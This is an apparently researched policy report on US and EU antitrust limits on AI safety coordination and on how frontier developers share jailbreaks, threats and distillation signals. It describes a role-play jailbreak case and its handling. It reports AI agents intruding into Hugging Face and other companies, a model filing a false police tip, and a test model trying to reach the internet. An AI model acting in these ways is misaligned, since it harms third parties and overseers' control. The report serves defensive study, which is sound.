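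Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition is good for the public. A court can weigh evidence that an agreement makes competition work better, but not a claim that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that would prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyer could hardly promise that in advance.

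The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others. They then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, they run a serious risk of a per se case. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

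Companies won't pause unless they can check that the others have paused and know what happens to one that cheats. The written terms that give them this assurance are also a plaintiff's best evidence, because companies that have agreed to them can't plausibly argue that they acted independently.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could violate antitrust law. The company says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting would require the other project's consent, and the charter says the two would work out the details case by case. Felstead argues that carrying out this clause could amount to an agreement to restrict output, although its conditions are so vague that it may never take effect.

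Much milder coordination raises the same problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the US government 30 days to review new models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time but fear losing sales if they did so alone. If they agreed on 60 days, the government could review each model more thoroughly, but competitors would have agreed to delay their products.

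### What the existing routes protect

American law offers several kinds of protection for cooperation between competitors, but these protections work better for research and warnings than for anything that affects release dates.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, it can also limit damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers that write an evaluation together could probably qualify. The act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such agreements, describes the protection as only partial. The process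 is also designed for formal written arrangements, so it doesn't suit a researcher who wants to call someone at another company about a new jailbreak.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it expects to challenge a specific proposal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, offers similar advisory opinions. Either can take months, as Just Security notes. That is too slow for an urgent warning but acceptable for a standing arrangement. In 2014 the Justice Department used a business review to clear a planned platform for sharing cyberattack data. A group of AI developers could submit its rules on what members may exchange, then send individual warnings under those rules without asking again.

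The closest precedent for AI warnings is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the two agencies issued in April 2014. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, which it distinguishes from information about prices, output or business plans. AI attack signatures fit the technical category well, but a plan to slow development clearly does not.

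A policy statement describes what federal enforcers intend to do. Courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind them or prevent lawsuits by customers or states. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which exchanging certain cyber threat information "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers some AI safety research, while Just Security maintains that it does not cover the newer AI risks. Unlike a stolen password used to reach a model's weights, a model that deceives its evaluators doesn't look like an ordinary cyber threat.

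The 2015 act was originally set to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it through short-term extensions. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a July 2026 bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, treats sharing information about cyber threats as permitted under current law. Because the extensions have been short, a company should confirm that the act is in force before relying on it.

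Until December 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies had issued in 2000 and which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several respondents urged them to address AI safety. In September 2026 the Justice Department was still considering whether to issue guidance on AI, and no replacement for the 2000 guidelines had become public by early December.

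In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for the first two exchanges in the table, and probably for the third if the companies remove the product details. None of these routes firmly protects an agreement to delay.

### The bill before Congress

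U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July 2026. The bill would allow companies to exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks in good faith without violating antitrust law. It would also allow them to agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

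The bill lists six covered risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, could steal, distil, weaponise or develop AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI could substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI could disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause its operators to lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
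- AI could substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, restrict or shut it down.
- AI could improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- AI could be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those harms or serves one of the four countries.

The list covers most of what safety teams mean by catastrophic risk. It leaves out many problems they work on every day, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or invent medical advice. Two companies sharing information about those problems would have to rely on existing law.

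To qualify, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill's definition lets an "insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes. The bill doesn't define "insubstantial." A joint delay almost always has commercial side effects, because every participant gains time to improve its product and faces less competition while it waits. A court would have to decide whether those effects were incidental or part of the reason for the delay.

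A company that receives information keeps its protection only if it uses the information for a covered security purpose and has reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. It might, for example, keep competitors' reports in a system that product planners can't open, and log everyone who reads them. These conditions apply only to recipients, so a company that shared a warning in good faith would apparently stay protected even if a competitor misused it.

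The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company can still be sued and face the expense of defending itself. To use the exemption, it must show that it probably acted in good faith and for the required exclusive purpose, and the outcome could depend on ordinary messages between employees.

Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies must also give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could apparently begin the delay the same day. The notice would stay secret, even if someone requested it under freedom of information law. This protects details of a dangerous capability, but customers might never learn why a product was late.

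Suppose two developers find that their new models can help design a pathogen, and agree to wait six weeks while they improve their safeguards. The risk is on the list, and they notify the Justice Department. A subscriber then sues over the delay. The companies' defence should succeed if their records show six weeks of work on safeguards, but it could fail if one chief executive wrote that the delay would be a good chance to catch up on computing capacity.

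The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, against any action that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent the injunction if the companies failed to meet their burden of proof, or if the attorney general showed that their action, though well meant, was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A long delay by American companies might increase these risks by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

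Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts, but the bill's list of prohibited conduct applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to agreements to delay. A delay designed to raise prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but companies would have less explicit warning of what they must not do. Congress could fix this by changing a few words.

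An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026, would have given enforcers more power (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have sought an injunction after determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive. The Senate bill drops the FTC's role and allows an injunction only on narrower grounds.

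The defence bill remained the most likely way for the exemption to become law. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, a week after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable) cites a mid-September Bloomberg report in which one person familiar with the matter said the Banks–Schiff bill was now part of the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

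It is unclear whether the exemption survived those negotiations. Congressional leaders had not released the final defence package by 4 December, though Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. This one faced unusual difficulty after the Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If the exemption doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

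### The argument over a waiver

The bill attracted little public opposition until Amodei's essay turned a technical question into a dispute about the power of large AI companies. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported a few days later that Ferguson, speaking personally, had responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He compared the combination to "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep new competitors out.

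OpenAI distanced itself from the request. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google. He and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was describing talks about safety, which existing law can accommodate, while Amodei also wanted companies to limit how fast they develop AI, which existing law probably can't accommodate. Asianet Newsable reported that the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow down.

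The Justice Department took a middle position. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Two enforcers from the Biden administration were also sceptical of an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor, said that legitimate safety and security work doesn't need one because antitrust law doesn't prohibit such work. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous products.

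Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November wanted guidance from the agencies and opposed a formal exemption. One, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all. Even if agencies promised in their guidance not to sue over a joint delay, they couldn't overrule the Supreme Court, and a private plaintiff could still sue and cite the same case.

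In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's comment that OpenAI would not wait for one. Holland & Knight notes that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call on the day he made it.

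The plaintiffs will need more than similar opinions. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and companies responding independently to the same danger may well say the same things. Still, a conditional promise is riskier than an unconditional one. In June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. To an antitrust lawyer, that sounds like an offer, and the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

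Critics of the waiver, including Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, believe that large AI companies would use safety as cover for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would protect today's leaders and that the accompanying regulation would burden start-ups that can't afford to comply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Some lawmakers also worry that the waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

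AI developers have an incentive to collude because training a frontier model is very expensive. A company in the lead would gain from an agreement that let everyone spend less while keeping the rankings as they are. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's word "narrow". However, critics lack evidence that AI developers have colluded. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that, a month before criticising the waiver, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases. Such competition makes an existing cartel less likely, but it also means that customers have more to lose if one forms.

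Supporters of an exemption reply that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes this case for information sharing, joint testing and pooled resources. A company lawyer who approves a phone call with a competitor gets little credit if it prevents an accident but a lot of blame if it leads to a lawsuit, so the easiest response is to refuse or to review the request for so long that researchers stop asking.

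The best evidence for this is the congressional testimony of Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation by foreign companies. According to Just Security, Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify such distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. The year of legal work behind the forum's information-sharing agreement is further evidence. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often blame company lawyers in off-the-record discussions.

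Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security analysis is by members of the Law Reform Institute, which drafted its own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. The analysis concedes that rivalry and personal hostility may also limit cooperation, and a company that doesn't want to help its competitors has an incentive to cite legal risk instead. The forum's members have also exchanged jailbreaks and vulnerabilities without an antitrust exemption. Antitrust fears have clearly slowed some cooperation, but nobody has shown how much more there would be without them.

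Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, pointed out that once companies can legally warn each other, they lose their excuse for staying silent. An exemption limited to information sharing would therefore show whether the law was the obstacle, with little harm to competition.

Agreements to delay deserve more suspicion because they affect customers directly and are harder to tell apart from a cartel. Existing law also offers them the least help, so a company that wants a coordinated slowdown needs Congress to act. Felstead points out that Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, and lawmakers would set the threshold instead of the companies that have to meet it.

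### How EU law treats the same exchanges

An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe, where competition authorities can act against agreements made elsewhere if they affect European customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition either "by object", meaning that they are harmful by nature, or by effect. The distinction resembles the two American standards, but under European law companies can in principle defend any agreement by proving that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains.

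Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", which can be looser than agreements. If one developer tells another when it plans to release a model, and the recipient says nothing and carries on competing, the authorities may presume that the recipient took the information into account. A company that receives such a message should reject it in writing.

Sharing attack signatures and evaluation methods should cause few problems in Europe if the companies leave out commercial details. Joint research is automatically exempt if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%, although the largest AI developers may well exceed that. The exemption doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Companies need to edit results from an unreleased model as they would in the United States. Exchanging release dates or agreeing to delay a release could count as a restriction by object.

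Technical cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law, as a case about diesel cars shows. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it. The three carmakers had held technical meetings about systems that clean exhaust gases. The Commission accepted some of this work, including a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. But the carmakers broke the law by agreeing on tank sizes and refill ranges, which assured each of them that the others would not clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers could break the same rule by agreeing on a safety standard and promising one another not to exceed it.

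## Passing on threats, flaws and incidents

Warnings about attacks and flaws are among the easiest things for competitors to share lawfully. In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement on sharing them. Because it is voluntary, a member can apparently keep a flaw to itself without breaching the agreement.

### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum says members may share three kinds of information:

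- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended behaviour. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on who the attackers are, how they get in, or the network addresses they use.
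- **Capabilities of concern** are dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

One event can fall into two categories. If criminals use a new jailbreak to write ransomware, the jailbreak is a vulnerability, and what the developer knows about the criminals is threat information. Details of the jailbreak and of the criminals may need to go to different people, since the team that retrains a model is rarely the team that bans accounts.

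The FMF deliberately kept the scope narrow to bring together the teams that build defences against the most serious risks. The agreement, like the bill before Congress, therefore seems to leave out everyday problems such as bad medical advice.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published a list of nine permitted uses of shared information. They include detecting attacks, testing the recipient's own models, repairing safeguards, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. A recipient may also train a model on data derived from a competitor's warning, if the aim is to close a known safety gap. The list does not include advertising the recipient's model as harder to jailbreak than the competitor's. These limits are difficult to enforce inside a company because the engineers who make a model refuse dangerous requests often work on the rest of its behaviour too.

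Much less is known about how members handle the information they receive. The FMF describes a legal and technical system for confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. But it has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't check how quickly a member should pass on a serious flaw, whether the sender can leave out a particular competitor, who inside each company may read the warning, or what happens to a member that misuses it.

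The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes members' joint work on dual-use prompts, in addition to the vulnerabilities and jailbreak collections they exchanged in the first year. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Under the agreement, members developed guidance on how models should answer such requests in biology and cybersecurity, along with data for testing them.

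By May 2026 the FMF reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it still gave no example. It could publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical time to a fix. These figures would not help attackers or reveal which company had the flaw.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the FMF separated three activities that companies and lawmakers often confuse. The table follows its distinctions, with examples added.

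| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn from each other and prevent harm | Tell an authority what happened | Contain the damage and recover |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, by a deadline | Immediately, while the incident is under way |
| Direction | Between all participants | From the company to the authority | Depends on the incident |
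| Example | A developer warns five competitors about a jailbreak | A developer notifies a regulator that its model caused serious harm | A developer shuts down a model's access and helps the victim |

The FMF runs an information-sharing channel but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Representative Delia Ramirez told a House hearing on 4 June 2026 that New York and California require developers to publish reports on safety incidents (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a federal bill that would create a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

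Near misses are better suited to sharing with competitors than to mandatory reporting to a regulator. Suppose a model in testing tries to reach the internet and a firewall stops it. No harm has occurred, and a regulator that required a report of every such event would soon have too many to read. Competitors would still want to know, because their own firewalls might not stop a similar attempt.

Telling competitors about problems and reporting them to regulators can also interfere with each other. If telling competitors automatically created a duty to report, companies would tell them less. The FMF warns lawmakers against this, and also against reporting deadlines so short that companies have to guess at the cause. Both warnings are reasonable, but they come from an organisation funded by the companies that would have to report. A law could avoid the conflict by basing the duty to report on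 what happened, regardless of whether the company had told anyone else.

### One jailbreak from discovery to fix

The FMF has not published its procedure, so an invented case is the best way to see what an exchange involves. Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags a conversation in which someone used a long role-play to get a model to help with a cyberattack when it should have refused.

The developer first has to recognise that it has found a new attack that probably works on other companies' models. An engineer busy with a queue of abuse cases may ban the user, adjust a filter and close the case without considering whether competitors have the same problem. A simple rule helps, such as sending every jailbreak that unlocks dangerous help to one named person, who decides the same day whether to pass it on.

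Next, the sender removes sensitive details, which should normally include the user's identity, the model's harmful answer and anything that reveals an unreleased product. Recipients still need the wording of the attack, the kinds of request it gets the model to answer and how often it works. If the sender removes too little, it may break a promise to its customers or expose its plans. The more common problem is probably that a cautious lawyer removes so much that nobody can reproduce the attack.

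The sender then chooses which companies to tell. A jailbreak that depends on images matters only to companies whose models accept images, while the role-play jailbreak could affect every company. Telling more companies leaves fewer of them exposed but makes a leak more likely. Messages also get lost, for instance because the contact at another firm has changed jobs. The FMF notes that information fails to reach the people who need it when nobody has the job of receiving it.

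The message should include how serious the flaw is, whether attackers are already using it and how widely the recipient may share the warning. Cybersecurity teams usually set sharing limits with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (named recipients only) through amber and green to clear (no limit). CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), which explains how AI companies can voluntarily send security information to the US government's cybersecurity agency, is itself labeled "clear". It is not publicly known whether the FMF uses these labels.

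Too many messages can be as harmful as too few, because a team that receives reports of 50 minor jailbreaks a week will stop reading them carefully and may miss an important one. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's executive director advises that channels prioritize useful signals over volume. The FMF's draft system for rating jailbreaks could help by letting recipients deal with the highest-scoring ones first.

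Once a recipient has reproduced the attack, it can retrain its model, add a filter or watch for similar conversations. A hurried fix may block only the exact wording in the warning, so attackers can get through by changing a few phrases. It may also block security professionals who ask similar questions for good reasons. If one company announces its fix before the others are ready, it tells attackers what weakness to look for in the other companies' models.

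Finally, the recipients should tell the sender whether the attack worked on their models and what stopped it. Companies have little incentive to do this, because an honest answer reveals a weakness to a competitor. But a sender that never hears back can't tell whether its warnings are useful and may stop sending them. The FMF could collect the answers and return only totals, for example that the attack worked on three companies' models and two of the companies fixed it within a week.

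The delays at each step add up. If a developer takes two days to recognise a jailbreak, five to get legal approval and one to send it, and recipients take another week to fix it, attackers have had 15 days to use it. Approving a standard form in advance could cut legal review from five days to a few hours, which is probably the easiest improvement available.

### When others heard about two incidents

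Two incidents in 2026 show how long people outside a company can wait to learn what its models have done.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week, and promised to contact any affected parties directly. It did not yet know whose AI agents had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. The five-day gap doesn't show how long OpenAI had known, or whether it had privately told other FMF members in the meantime.

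More detail came slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, when AI executives were publicly demanding an explanation, OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI followed two days later with a seven-point update. Forlini (2026) compared the update unfavourably with the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check what had happened, and with METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on an outside assessment of how the models behaved.

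OpenAI may have had good reasons for publishing less, since it was still investigating. OpenAI and Hugging Face also seem to have cooperated well in private. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage, while arguing that no company can solve AI safety by working in secret. But helping the victim of an incident does not help a competitor that is running similar tests at the time. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests. If Anthropic heard of the problem only on 21 July, an earlier private warning could have prompted it to check its tests sooner.

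In the other incident, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam. But developers can share only the incidents they have noticed, so for much of the summer Anthropic could not have told other developers about this one.

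A company can find its own delays by recording when each incident happened, when staff noticed it, and when the company told the victim, its competitors, the authorities and the public. In the Philadelphia case, those dates would point to a need for better monitoring. For the Hugging Face intrusion, they would show whether OpenAI warned competitors before it told the public. An early warning doesn't have to explain the cause. A message telling competitors to check whether their test environments could reach the internet would have been enough to act on.

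### Distillation and the response to it

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor trains on a model's outputs without permission. Meserole argues that this is also a safety problem, because the new model acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the competitor then releases the new model openly, anyone can use those abilities without having to get around refusals.

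American companies made their main accusations within two weeks in February 2026. Google reported distillation attempts on 12 February, the same day OpenAI wrote to a House committee about DeepSeek. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

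None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Anthropic said it had identified them with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Competitors were therefore already sharing information about such activity by February.

Developers have good reason to pass on threats, because each company sees only part of a campaign. By Anthropic's figures, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not look odd for a programmer who uses Claude every day. The accounts stood out because they sent near-identical prompts, worked to the same schedule and sometimes shared payment methods.

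Now suppose that one payment card has opened eight accounts at each of five AI companies. Eight accounts could belong to a small business, but 40 accounts that all ask for step-by-step reasoning look much more suspicious. The companies could pool several such signals:

- payment details that recur across accounts
- network addresses and known proxy services, which hide where a user is
- new accounts that immediately use their full allowance
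- prompts that repeat the same structure thousands of times

Pooling these signals can expose the payment and network data of customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Companies can reduce the exposure by exchanging scrambled codes, which show that two of them have seen the same card without revealing its number. Anthropic also found that proxy services mix distillation with ordinary requests to make it harder to spot, so companies should treat a match as a reason to investigate the account rather than as proof.

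In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. According to the Hindustan Times' version, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

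Meserole told the June hearing that FMF members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. This is compatible with the earlier account, because members can tell each other which network addresses look suspicious without jointly deciding to block them.

A company can still act against attackers without its competitors' agreement. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that in January Google had taken down IPIDEA, a proxy network that more than 500 groups of attackers used for purposes including distillation. The takedown also protected Google's competitors.

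The US government has since asked for more cooperation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends that developers compare activity with each other, with cloud platforms and with services that resell access to models. It also recommends subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers. This could harm legitimate customers who are wrongly suspected, because they would have no way of knowing their answers were worse.

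Distillation is an awkward subject for a safety channel because the companies have so much money at stake. American officials have estimated that it costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to the Bloomberg report. A group of competitors that meets to protect its revenue deserves more suspicion than one that meets to prevent a biological attack, even if both exchange the same list of network addresses. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) suggested a sensible limit: concentrating on measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse. Toner also warned that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse not to tell governments and the public about risks.

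Distillation may also be shortening the time defenders have. Meserole told the June hearing that comparable abilities used to appear outside the United States 12 to 18 months after the leading American models had them, but that the gap had fallen to roughly four to six months. He thought the growth of distillation was partly responsible. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by "a couple months".

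Both men were speaking from memory, and neither explained how he had measured the gap. They were also describing slightly different gaps, since Meserole was talking about foreign models and Cable about open ones. Both had an interest in the issue, as Meserole's members want clearer permission to act against distillation and Cable wanted the government to fund American open-weight models. Even so, if the gap is under six months, a safeguard on an American model may delay a determined attacker by less than that, and a warning that takes weeks to reach other companies uses up a good part of that time.

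### Who is left out

Defense One (2026) reported that Chinese distillers also targeted Grok, SpaceXAI's model. But SpaceXAI does not belong to the FMF, through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were comparing evidence. The three companies would have needed another channel to share signals with SpaceXAI.

In May 2026 the FMF still described including other frontier developers as future work. Smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral have the same problem as SpaceXAI and fewer staff to deal with it. An attacker who finds that a jailbreak no longer works on Claude and ChatGPT can try it on a model whose developer was never warned about it. The members' fixes could therefore push some attacks towards the companies least able to handle them.

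Admitting everyone would create other problems. A start-up of 20 people may have nobody who can keep a list of working jailbreaks secure, and members will share less with a large group they don't know. The FMF could admit smaller companies to part of the exchange. For instance, it could send them only the jailbreaks that work on their models, after members have fixed their own models.

Some companies outside the FMF have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, SpaceX and others launched in late July. According to Lau and colleagues, its members promise to build and share open security tools. These tools help companies that can't join a confidential exchange, but the alliance can't publish a working attack before anyone has fixed the flaw it exploits.

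Safety information is hardest to share with Chinese developers. American companies can't tell the companies they accuse of distillation how they detect it. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, promising to work towards sharing safety information, but American agencies now accuse it of distillation. Yet Z.AI also makes GLM 5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to help contain the July intrusion. People worldwide build on Chinese open-weight models, so a flaw that lets one of these models assist with a biological weapon endangers Americans as much as anyone else.

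The best things to exchange with Chinese developers are warnings that help a developer protect its model without revealing how American companies watch their users. A warning about a jailbreak that unlocks help with pathogens might qualify if it left out any hazardous answers. American companies would need to check export control law first. Meserole has asked the government to clarify what that law allows even for security information shared within the industry.

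### The government clearinghouse

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump had required it in an executive order on 2 June. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The FMF's members warn each other about weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, while Gold Eagle collects weaknesses in ordinary software, such as a program that runs a water plant. AI models are now finding these software weaknesses in large numbers. If a developer's model finds one in a web browser, Gold Eagle is an obvious place to report it.

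The clearinghouse is supposed to stop companies from searching the same software twice, decide which flaws are most urgent and send instructions for fixing them to the people who need them. Inside Privacy noted that it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities when it launched. Two weeks later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed important questions about it that were still open.

Gold Eagle will help only if somebody fixes the flaws it collects. Cable told the June hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with its Mythos model, and that only 6%, or about 90, had been repaired. Many of the others are presumably in free software maintained by volunteers. Faster warnings mostly add to these volunteers' backlog, so developers that report flaws should include tested repairs where they can.

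Companies may also wonder what the government will do with a flaw before it is fixed. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reminded the same hearing that the National Security Agency had kept a vulnerability secret for its own use, and that hostile governments and criminals later exploited it. He objected that the executive order did not rule out the government using early access to AI models in the same way. The agency belongs to the Department of War, one of the three departments running Gold Eagle. A developer can protect the public against this risk by reporting a flaw to the software's maker and the government at the same time.

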